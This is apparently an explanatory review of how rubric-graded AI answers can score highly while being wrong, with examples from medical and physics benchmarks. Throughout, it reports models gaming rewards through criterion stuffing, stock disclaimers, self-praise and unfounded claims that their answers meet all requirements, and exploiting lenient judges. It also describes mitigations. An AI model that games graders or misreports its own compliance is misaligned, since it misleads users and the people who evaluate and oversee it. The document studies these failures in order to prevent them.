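Students also behave differently when they know how examiners will score them. Mahmoud describes a study by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions to collect facts, and did better on the checklist but worse on the broader ratings. Students who expected the ratings showed the opposite pattern, asking more open questions and paying more attention to their relationship with the patient. A checklist may therefore measure skill less well once students prepare for it.

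Researchers can test how essay-scoring software responds to a particular addition by changing one thing in an essay and scoring it again. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reviews earlier work of this kind. In 2002, Powers and colleagues reported that writers could raise their scores from e-rater, an early scoring program, by repeating sentences or whole paragraphs. Stock phrases such as "on the other hand" could also have a disproportionate effect. In 2025, Ravindran and Choi found the same weakness in a newer neural network, where duplicating an essay raised its score by an average of 0.93 on a scale of 1 to 6.

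Walsh and Ivan tested a system that uses large language models to score short answers about difficult situations, such as two friends who disagree about how to run a group project. The language model checks each answer for features of a good response, such as ways to resolve the conflict, and a statistical model turns them into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 real answers and scored them again. They measured the change in scores with Cohen's d, an effect size expressed in standard deviations.

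| Alteration | Mean score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence naming the skill under test | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Restatement of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

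Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer without raising the score, so this system did not reward length alone. Off-topic answers lost many points, but an answer to the wrong question on the same skill kept about two-thirds of the points above the minimum of 1, presumably because it contained some of the behaviour the system scores. The stock sentence worked similarly, by promising good behaviour without applying it to the situation.

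These results come from one system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. The alterations were also simple and fixed in advance. A student who could submit thousands of versions and see each score might find additions that raise the score much more than the stock sentence does. A model trained with reinforcement learning is in roughly that position.

### Applying these lessons to AI answers

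The lesson about discriminating items applies most directly to rubrics. A reviewer should ask both whether a criterion is relevant and which wrong conclusion it would expose. "Mentions troponin" is relevant to the chest pain question, but an answer with the wrong conclusion can also meet it.

Completeness still deserves credit when the task requires it. Chumley recommends checklists for procedures with one best sequence, such as inserting an intravenous line or preparing an aircraft for take-off. A rubric for an AI-written surgical safety protocol could reasonably require every step, but that approach would work poorly for a difficult diagnosis.

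Global ratings and graded items are harder to transfer because they depend on examiners who know medicine. The Leeds examination used about 500 trained assessors, most of them practising clinicians. Sharma and colleagues' judges had trouble with partial credit, so a cheap model judge may not be able to tell an adequate exploration of a patient's falls from a good one.

An AI model also needs much less time to be thorough than a doctor does. In a six-minute station, every unnecessary question uses time that the candidate might need for the diagnosis. A model can add another paragraph in seconds, so it can include the right conclusion and every item on the list. An expert model therefore need not score low on a thoroughness rubric the way the family physicians did. But the reader then has to find the conclusion among the additions, and some of them may be false, whereas an unnecessary question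 to a standardized patient mostly wastes time.

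## How can an answer meet most of the criteria and still be wrong?

Meeting other criteria can make up for a wrong conclusion, and this distorts the score most when the conclusion is worth a small share of the points. If the conclusion is one of ten equal criteria, an answer that gets it wrong can still score 90%.

### A ten-criterion example

A couple and their daughter come to a clinic with headaches and nausea. All three fell ill on the day they switched on their gas boiler for the winter. They feel better whenever they leave the house, and none of them has a fever. A pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate the oxygen in the blood, reads 99% for each of them, which is normal. The doctor asks a language model what is wrong and what to do.

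The most likely cause is carbon monoxide, an odorless gas that a faulty boiler can release. It replaces oxygen in the blood, but an ordinary oximeter can't distinguish the two, so a badly poisoned patient can have a normal reading.

Suppose one model gives a long answer: "All three fell ill on the same day, when the boiler came on for the winter, and they feel better away from home. Nobody has a fever. Carbon monoxide, migraine or a stomach virus could cause this. But their oxygen readings are 99%, which rules out carbon monoxide. This is probably a virus, so they can go home and rest. They should have the boiler serviced before spring and come back if anyone faints or becomes confused."

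Another model gives a shorter answer: "This is probably carbon monoxide poisoning, because they all feel better away from home. An oximeter can't detect it, so the 99% reading doesn't rule it out. Give all three oxygen, measure carbon monoxide in their blood, and keep them out of the house until an engineer has checked the boiler."

| Criterion (one point each) | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
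| Notes that all three fell ill on the same day | met | not met |
| Notes that the illness began when the boiler came on | met | not met |
| Notes that they feel better away from home | met | met |
| Notes that nobody has a fever | met | not met |
| Mentions carbon monoxide | met | met |
| Names two other possible causes | met | not met |
| Gives the oxygen readings | met | met |
| Recommends a check of the boiler | met | met |
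| Says which symptoms should bring the family back | met | not met |
| Concludes that carbon monoxide is the likeliest cause and that the readings do not rule it out | not met | met |
| **Score** | **0.9** | **0.5** |

The answer that sends the family back to the boiler easily gets the higher score, and five of its nine points are for repeating facts the doctor had supplied. All nine criteria are reasonable, since a good doctor would use the timing and the relief outdoors to reach the diagnosis. But they only check whether something is mentioned, so the long answer earns the points without using the facts.

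The designer could give the conclusion more weight. If it weighs $w$ and every other criterion weighs 1, the long answer scores $9/(9+w)$ and the short one $(4+w)/(9+w)$. The short answer scores higher only if $w$ is greater than 5, the number of other criteria it misses. With a weight of 6, the scores are 0.60 and 0.67. If the rubric had 29 other criteria, and the long answer met all of them while the short one met four, the conclusion would need a weight above 25, but the PRBench scale stops at 10.

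### Failure score retention

Aich and colleagues define failure score retention (FSR) as the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others:

$$\text{FSR} = \max_{i \in C}\left(1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the set of core criteria. A criterion is core if most of a panel of five experts, all simulated by GPT-5.5, call it essential. The maximum comes from the core criterion with the least weight, because that one costs least to fail. If a rubric has $n$ criteria of equal positive weight, the formula reduces to $1 - 1/n$:

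| Equal criteria | FSR | Weight one criterion would need for its failure to halve the score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 29 |

The last column assumes that every other criterion weighs 1. Across 60 rubrics that human experts wrote for professional and programming tasks, the mean FSR was 0.950, the same as for a rubric of 20 equally weighted criteria.

A rubric can have a high FSR even if its designer chose the weights well. If it has ten core criteria, at least one carries no more than a tenth of the weight, so FSR cannot fall below 0.90. Adding essential checks can therefore raise FSR. FSR is also computed as if an answer fails only one criterion, but in a long calculation one early mistake often spoils several later results.

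It often helps to calculate the score an answer can keep after failing a particular requirement. Aich and colleagues give the example of a memo on whether to freeze a project for outside review. A bad rubric gives five points each for the filename, an error figure and clear headings, and one point for the right recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can keep 15 of 16 points, or 94%. A better rubric gives five points for the recommendation and its reason, three for the figure and one for the filename, so the same mistake leaves at most 4 of 9 points, or 44%.

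Published rubrics vary widely in how much a wrong conclusion lowers the score. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark on natural hazards, uses a template that reserves 3 or 4 of 20 points for the final conclusion, so an answer that gets it wrong could still earn 80% to 85%. The template limits this by withholding full credit from any step that depends on an incorrect result. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, has more than 70 criteria per task, with weights from 1 to 5. In a rubric of 70 such criteria, even the most important one can be worth at most 5/74 of the score, or about 7%. By contrast, *APEX-Agents* (2026) averages about four criteria per task and gives credit only for what is needed to complete the task. Some of its banking tasks require just one number, which an agent can reach only by updating many intermediate values correctly.

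When a rubric has a pass mark, an answer can lose points for an error and still count as a success. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 7 out of 10 points as success on research questions in physics, chemistry and biology. One of its physics rubrics, on waves in a plasma, gives 1.5 points for the condition under which a wave becomes unstable. An answer could get that condition wrong, score 8.5 and pass. However, most of the other points in this rubric require particular equations, so most of the physics in such an answer would still be right.

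### High scores on unresolved physics questions

*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often high-scoring work leaves the research question unresolved. Its benchmark, PhysClosureBench, has 50 tasks drawn from published physics studies, many of them about how electrons respond to very short laser pulses. For each task, the model receives a research question, chooses its own method, runs the calculations and submits a report. Seven models attempted every task three times, for 1,050 attempts in total.

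Each attempt received two grades. The first was a score out of 10, from twenty criteria worth half a point each. They cover the setup, the calculated results, the identification of important features, the physical mechanism, and the checks and limits on the conclusion. The second was a separate judgment, on a scale from RC0 to RC4, of how fully the attempt had resolved the research question:

| Level | Meaning |
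|---|---|
| RC4 | The question is resolved |
| RC3 | The main conclusion has support, but an important check or limit is missing |
| RC2 | The core results exist, but the mechanism or another key requirement is unresolved |
| RC1 | An essential result is missing |
| RC0 | The central calculation is missing or invalid |

The two grades usually rose together. But 83 (36.2%) of the 229 attempts that scored at least 8 fell short of RC4, and 55 of those 83 were at RC2.

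These 83 attempts met nearly all the criteria for setup and results. They failed 16.0% of the identification criteria and 20.8% of the mechanism criteria, compared with 2.1% and 3.0% among the high-scoring attempts that reached RC4. In one case, the model produced the required spectra and separated the contributions to the signal, but never connected them to the physical mechanism.

Mechanism criteria, which reward explanation, carried 37% of the points on average, more than any other group. But a typical task spread those points over about seven criteria, so failing 20.8% of them lowered the score by only about 0.8 points out of 10. Gaps in identification lowered it by about 0.3 more. An attempt could explain most of the physics and still miss the one step that answered the question.

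The threshold explains part of the result, since an attempt can score 8 with four criteria unmet, any of which may be essential. The scoring rule also gives half a point for each conditional check that does not apply to an attempt, so some attempts reached 8 partly on points that required no work.

The grading adds more uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the seven models compared, assigned both grades. Five people with physics training reviewed a selection of its verdicts on individual criteria and agreed with 81.8% of them. They agreed with 60 of the 79 verdicts (75.9%) on criteria linked to resolving the question. Mao and colleagues deliberately selected verdicts with scientific consequences, so these rates may not hold for the whole rubric. The reviewers also did not grade the RC levels. Because they disagreed with almost a quarter of the verdicts they reviewed on resolving the question,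 the true share could be noticeably higher or lower than 36.2%.

### Evidence from other benchmarks

A program can check a final answer without a model's judgment if the answer comes from a fixed vocabulary. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 24 questions about tissue data, such as which patterns of gene activity mark the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to its metastases. Four model judges separately scored the analysis against a rubric of key decisions.

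Only 34.2% of the runs in the top tenth by rubric score had the right final answer. The rubric scores were still informative, since only 5.9% of all scored runs were right. Runs with the right answer averaged 72.2% on the rubric, compared with 45.8% for the others. The researchers read a selection of runs and found some in which most of the analysis was good but the final target was wrong.

Disagreement among judges is an unlikely explanation, since their scores correlated at 0.93 on average. However, the program failed answers that gave only part of the expected result or used a term outside the vocabulary, and it could reject a valid conclusion that the researchers had not foreseen. Some of the high-scoring failures may therefore have been less wrong than they looked. Diks and colleagues rank models by the final answer and use the rubric only to diagnose where a run went wrong.

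*EverydayBench* (2026), which tests everyday digital work, found much less of a problem. A run passes if it scores at least 85% overall and at least 3 out of 5 on every component of the rubric. Removing the second condition let only five more runs pass, raising the pass rate from 31.72% to 32.06%, so high-scoring runs almost never had a very weak component. But a run with a wrong conclusion could still pass if the same component also covered several things the run did well.

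Average scores are a poor measure of how many tasks are complete. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), AI agents continue tasks that other agents have started. Given a structured record of the earlier work, GPT-5.4 averaged 92.76 out of 100 but met every criterion on only 52.1% of tasks. The criteria it missed on the other tasks may have been minor, so those results were not necessarily wrong. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. With the structured record, the model Kimi met every criterion on 67 more tasks, although its average score fell by 3.33 points.

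### Missing, wrong and unsupported conclusions

An answer can fail the last criterion in the boiler example in several ways. Suppose three answers meet the other nine criteria and end differently:

- "Any of these causes is possible." The conclusion is missing.
- "The normal readings rule out carbon monoxide, so this is a virus." The conclusion is wrong.
- "This is carbon monoxide, because winter headaches usually are." The conclusion is right, but the reason is bad and the answer never deals with the oxygen readings.

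All three answers score 0.9, but they would have different effects. The first would leave the decision to the doctor, the second would send the family back to a dangerous house, and the third would protect this family but give the doctor a rule that will fail with other patients. If the criterion required only the diagnosis, the third answer would score 1.0.

The PhysClosureBench levels separate some of these failures. In one task, the models had to work out whether an electron's collision with the atom it leaves can explain a shift in its direction, and whether the explanation still holds when the atom's pull has a shorter range. Gemini 3.1 Pro's report said that the shift always shrinks as the laser gets stronger, but its own data showed the shift growing in some cases and growing then shrinking in others. It scored 4.5 and reached RC2. GPT-5.6 Sol described and explained the changes correctly,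 but its calculation showed that the strongest laser field might be outside the range where its approximation works. Its report did not resolve this, so it scored 9.5 and reached only RC3. The levels do not fully separate incorrect conclusions from unsupported ones, because RC2 can mean that a main conclusion is either.

A rubric can separate wrong conclusions from missing ones by deducting points for errors, as *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* does. If the boiler rubric took off half a criterion's points for an error, the answer with no conclusion would score 0.90 and the one that blames a virus 0.85. The wrong answer would then rank lower, but a difference of 0.05 hardly reflects the danger. The penalty is a fraction of one criterion's weight, so it shrinks as the rubric gets longer.

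A rubric can also grade how wrong the conclusion is. *ClinDEF* (2025), which tests models on clinical reasoning, gives up to 30 points for the diagnosis. A generally correct diagnosis that omits a complication or makes some inferences without direct evidence gets 15 to 20. A dangerous error, such as mistaking a torn aorta for a strained muscle, gets 0 to 4. However, the rubric gives up to 10 more points for listing possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, so an answer that wrongly rejects the torn aorta could still earn some of those points for listing it.

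These scales still catch only errors that a criterion covers. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a test where researchers inserted errors into medical answers. Clinicians judged that many of the errors could change the diagnosis or treatment, but the rubrics were especially poor at detecting wrong doses and thresholds.

### When partial credit is fair

Designers give partial credit to record partial work, which is sometimes what they need to know. *iOSWorld* (2026) breaks each phone task into an average of 8.4 criteria, and its best agent met 81% of them on average. When an agent finds the right flight but never books it, its developer benefits from knowing where it stopped, but the traveller still has no ticket.

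Partial credit also helps to compare models on hard tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), four of the seven models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their attempts at difficult programming tasks, so a pass-or-fail score would have put all four close to zero. With partial credit they scored from 32.2% to 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three. But Vrdoljak and colleagues warn that with partial credit alone, a code change could score well even if it lacked an essential property, so they cap the score when certain criteria fail.

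*MKA* rejects all-or-nothing scoring because one small omission or one mistake by the judge would fail the whole task. Such failures are more likely when a rubric is long. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its mistakes are independent. A perfect answer would then pass a 70-criterion rubric with probability $0.99^{70}$, or about 49%. Its additive score would fall by only about 1% on average.

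In some subjects, most of the points should go to the arguments rather than the conclusion. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, uses German examination law as its main example. Under that law, examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently with weighty reasons, though they may give it fewer points than a stronger solution if the argument is weak. Two candidates can therefore reach opposite results and both do well.

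The long answer about the boiler still doesn't deserve a score of 0.9. The facts support only one diagnosis, the doctor will act on the one the answer gives, and the nine criteria it met don't help the family. A benchmark can keep the benefits of partial credit by reporting two results, as Mao and colleagues do, one for the work done and one for whether it resolved the question. Reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward, so developers who train on a rubric have to change how the points combine if they want to stop points for other criteria from making up for a wrong conclusion.

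## Why do longer answers collect more points?

Each statement in an answer is another chance to meet a criterion, and rubric scoring usually deducts nothing for a statement that meets none. A model can therefore raise its score by criterion stuffing, which means adding material because it may meet criteria, whether or not it helps the reader.

Longer answers may also score higher because they are better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) notes that extra length can add valuable information but also gives an answer more chances to meet positive criteria.

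### The expected gain from ten more statements

Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria worth one point each, none of them negative, and an answer meets ten. The model then adds statements on the general topic. Each has an independent 2% chance of meeting any particular one of the ten remaining criteria, so the first adds 0.2 points on average. After $n$ statements, a given criterion is still unmet with probability $0.98^n$, so the expected number of extra points is

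$$10\,(1 - 0.98^{n})$$

| Statements added | Expected extra points | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.83 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 6.36 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 8.67 | 0.93 |

The gain from each added statement shrinks because later statements often meet criteria that earlier ones have already met, but it never becomes a loss. If one added statement in ten is false, the first ten contain one false claim on average, and that claim doesn't affect the score unless a criterion covers it. Even if the rubric took off a point for every false claim, the first ten statements would still add 0.83 points on average, and further statements would keep raising the average score up to the 35th.

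A gain of this size matters in reinforcement learning because a common method compares each answer's score with the average for the same question. If half the answers include the ten statements, those answers score about 0.05 above the average, and the update makes padding more likely. The model can also learn which kinds of statement tend to earn points, which raises the 2% chance. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training on rubrics made answers more complete but less concise and less accurate.

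### Forms of criterion stuffing

An answer can collect more points by listing every possible diagnosis. Suppose a rubric gives a point for mentioning the right disease, and a model assigns a 20% probability to each of five diseases. Naming one earns 0.2 points on average, while naming all five earns the full point but doesn't help the doctor who asked decide between them. Giving the point only if the answer names the right disease as the most likely one would remove this advantage.

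Disclaimers are easier to learn because the same sentence works for many questions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that safety statements carried 8.4% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. One criterion requires the answer to tell the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. A stock sentence meets this criterion, even if the rest of the answer contains dangerous advice.

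Headings and citations can work the same way. The ankle surgery rubric in RubricHub gave points for a heading with a fixed title, regardless of the text below it. Three papers on another subject would satisfy a criterion such as "cites at least three sources", and a judge that sees only the answer could not check what the papers contain.

A model can also write that its answer meets the requirements. This adds nothing the criteria ask for, but it may lead the judge to mark unmet criteria as met. Such a claim could help with every criterion, whereas a diagnosis or disclaimer usually helps with one or two.

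### Early signs in training

In early experiments for *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, and the model added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. In one published example, a teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The model explains after most of the jokes which requirements they meet, adds a paragraph claiming that the whole set meets them, revises one joke, and then copies out the set again and again.

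In response, the researchers trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the answer contain no artifacts such as "very verbose self-evaluation" and that its last sentence be complete. The model earned a reward only if it met every criterion.

He and colleagues report that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples rather than counts. Another example shows a limit of the improved judge. A user asks for a party invitation in the voice of a friendly dragon, with only five exclamation points. The model trained with the original judge keeps rewriting the invitation and recounting the exclamation points. The model trained with the improved judge writes the invitation once, but uses ten exclamation points.

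An all-or-nothing reward also reduces the incentive to stuff an answer with extra statements, since an added statement earns nothing unless the answer meets every other criterion too. A model trained this way fully satisfied 58.1% of the AdvancedIF rubrics, compared with 53.6% for a model rewarded for the share of criteria met. The benchmark counts only complete successes, which favours the all-or-nothing model. The other model still did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, at 64.4% against 56.4%.

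*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar trouble with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In early runs that trained only a few abilities, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks, and wrote a separate rubric to detect them. The rubric flags praise of the user's question in the first sentence and praise of the answer itself anywhere in the text. "This is a great question" counts, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not, because it praises the subject.

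An answer with either kind of praise gets zero. This rule would be harsh for ranking models, since a correct diagnosis could lose every point for a polite opening. It is more reasonable in training, where the model can easily drop the phrase. Huang and colleagues report that the rule prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but they give no figures. They also reduce the extra reward for doing well on one dimension past a threshold, so adding more material of the same kind earns less.

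### Can a rubric help a judge see past length?

Rubrics with good criteria can also make a judge less susceptible to length and formatting. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) selected 1,147 pairs of answers that were likely to mislead a judge. People had preferred one answer in each pair. In some pairs, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, has better formatting or sounds more confident. Others involve complicated instructions or faulty reasoning. Experts wrote a rubric for each question, usually with four to six yes-or-no criteria, without seeing the answers.

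The table shows how often several models picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they generated themselves, and with the human one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
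| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than guessing, which is possible because the pairs were designed to be hard. Generated rubrics helped every judge, but human rubrics helped far more. The figures combine all types of pairs, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from judges being less swayed by length.

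The generated rubrics often rewarded the wrong things. Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of generating rubrics and found that 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. The generated rubrics also missed about half or more of the human criteria. For example, one user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, while the generated one rewards assuming 3% and calculating a result. The answer with more content therefore scores higher under the generated rubric, even though it relies on a made-up rate.

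Generating more criteria did not help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4. But giving Gemini-3-Flash eight human criteria instead of two raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3%. When a rubric lists many marginal criteria, each statement added to an answer, even a loosely related one, is more likely to meet one of them than it would be with a short list of essential requirements.

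Judges still made mistakes with the human rubrics. One task was to write a screenplay about a real quarterback from the NFL, the American football league. The judge noted that neither answer named one, then chose the answer that met four of the five criteria. A real quarterback was essential under the human rubric, but the judge let other criteria make up for the omission.

### Length-adjusted scores

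Another remedy is to charge for length directly. OpenAI does this when it reports results on HealthBench and on HealthBench Professional, a related test of answers to clinicians. With scores on a scale of 0 to 100 and $L$ as the length of the answer in characters, OpenAI's rule is

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - c\,\frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

The rate $c$ is 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, 2.99 for HealthBench, 3.92 for a harder version, HealthBench Hard, and 0.20 for another version, HealthBench Consensus. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, while longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. The rate for HealthBench Consensus may be low because scores there are already around 95, so extra text can add few points.

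OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) keeps the same rule and adds newer models. On HealthBench, the adjustment changes the comparison considerably:

| Model | Mean length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 |

GPT-5.1 Instant leads GPT-5.3 Instant by 2.9 points before the adjustment for length and ties with it afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol has a higher raw score than either while writing less, so longer answers can't explain its improvement. On HealthBench Professional, it scored 15.9 raw points more than GPT-5.5 Instant with answers only 119 characters longer on average, and the adjustment hardly changes that lead.

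Some questions need long answers, which is the obvious objection to a length penalty. Suppose a clinician asks for a comparison of six drugs. A good answer of 5,000 characters loses 8.8 points at the HealthBench Professional rate, while a 3,500-character answer that leaves out two of the drugs loses 4.4. The complete answer still scores higher if covering the last two drugs adds more than 4.4 points, as it probably would in a sensible rubric. At the HealthBench Hard rate, covering them would have to add more than 11.8 points, so including a useful but lightly weighted detail could lower the score.

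The penalty rate may also be too high for useful text. OpenAI estimated it by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. When a model writes more, it gains some points from padding and others from useful content, and the estimate combines the two. A designer could instead set the length allowed without penalty separately for each question, perhaps from several good expert answers, but this would take more work and might reward matching the experts' length.

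The adjustment also doesn't eliminate stuffing. In the earlier example, the first added statement gained an average of one point on a 100-point scale. If each statement takes 100 characters, the HealthBench rate deducts 0.6 points for it, so stuffing would still raise the score for the first 26 statements.

If developers used the rule without limits as a training reward, it could favor answers that are too short. A blank answer with a raw score of 0 would receive an adjusted score of 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, not far below GPT-5.3 Instant's 20.2. Deducting points for excess length without adding points for brevity would avoid this.

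### Penalties for repetition

A penalty for repetition is less likely than a penalty for length to punish a long answer that needs the space, such as one that describes six drugs in six different paragraphs. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats repetitive text as a critical violation, along with inconsistent use of language. This rule would penalize the model that kept copying out its kindergarten jokes. It could also penalize a discharge letter that deliberately repeats a warning at the end, so the designer would need to allow for useful repetition.

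The rule does little against most other stuffing. A list of ten unlikely diagnoses contains no repetition, and a disclaimer may appear only once per answer even if the model adds it to every answer. Detecting that habit requires comparing answers to different questions.

### Penalties discovered during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) automate this comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Their method, Dynalize, corrects a preference reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Every five training steps, a second language model is shown 32 answers from 16 questions, along with which ones scored above the average for their question. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward seems to encourage, and can then write one new penalty for a habit that appears in answers to at least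 two questions.

A judge checks every later answer against the current penalties, and each one that applies takes 0.5 off the reward. The system drops a penalty when the sampled answers no longer trigger it. The training reward for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is therefore

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{preference}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise.

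The researchers trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing, and measured quality with a separate benchmark for each. Without the penalties, the preference score kept rising while the benchmark scores eventually fell.

| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Preference reward only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
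| Creative writing | Preference reward only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Some of the habits would be hard to predict. Without penalties, about 60% of counseling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The "Okay" habit spread under Dynalize too, until a penalty for it took effect. At the end of training, the average counseling reply had more than four of the listed habits without penalties and fewer than two under Dynalize.

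Each of these penalties targets a specific habit, so an answer doesn't lose points for length alone. But a habit may be common because it is correct. Most good answers about sudden, crushing chest pain tell the reader to call an ambulance, and a model that searches for repeated patterns might wrongly flag this advice as padding. Checking that the habit appears in answers to several questions would not prevent this error, so an expert should review proposed penalties in medicine or law.

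Baldo and colleagues did not test the method on a rubric reward, though a developer could subtract the same penalties from a rubric score. *CARE* (2026) instead changes the rubric during training, by rewriting a criterion the model has learned to exploit or adding one for a fault the rubric missed. Rewriting a criterion sometimes handles stuffing better than a penalty does. If a model lists every diagnosis to earn a point for mentioning the right one, a penalty for long lists would also lower the score of an answer to a doctor who wanted all the possible diagnoses. A criterion that requires the answer to identify the most likely diagnosis stops rewarding the model for listing the others, without penalizing the list.

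## Is the grader at fault or the rubric?

A model can raise its rubric score in two ways without improving its answers. It can learn to write things that the judge wrongly accepts, or it can meet the criteria as written while getting worse in ways that no criterion covers. A better judge would reduce the first problem but not the second, because the rubric would still be incomplete.

Mahmoud and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They compared a weak judge with a strong one on the same rubrics, then had the strongest judges compare answers with and without a rubric.

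### The four training runs

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and, separately, on science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other, and kept the remaining settings the same.

Three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded answers from each stage of training against the same rubrics. None of them had a part in the training, so the trained model could not have learned their particular weaknesses.

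Before training, the researchers compared possible judges' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the original model. The table gives shares of all verdicts.

| Judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Gives credit the panel refuses | Refuses credit the panel gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
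| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o-mini mostly grades too generously, especially in science. A model in training can exploit generous mistakes, while harsh ones only lower its score.

### Credit that the panel rejects

The exploitation rate measures how much of the model's apparent progress is false. It covers only the criteria that the training judge newly marks as met between two points in training:

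$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose the training judge newly credits eight criteria in an answer about the family with the boiler. The panel judges all accept three of these, all reject four, and disagree about the last. The exploitation rate is 4/8, or 50%, because a split verdict does not count as a rejection.

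| Training judge | Subject | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% | 28% |

The early rates are much higher than the error rates in the previous table because they exclude the many criteria the judge correctly marks as not met. Late in training, the rates were roughly two-thirds lower under the strong judge than under the weak one.

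A rising rate does not prove that the model has learned the judge's weaknesses. Early on, the model can earn many points by actually meeting the criteria. As those points run out, the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit, even if the model does nothing to cause them. In that case the panel's scores should level off, but under the weak judge they fell slightly. In medicine, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score was highest at the end.

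HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 at step 350 and still scored 31.6 at step 450. Training a larger model did not help either. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

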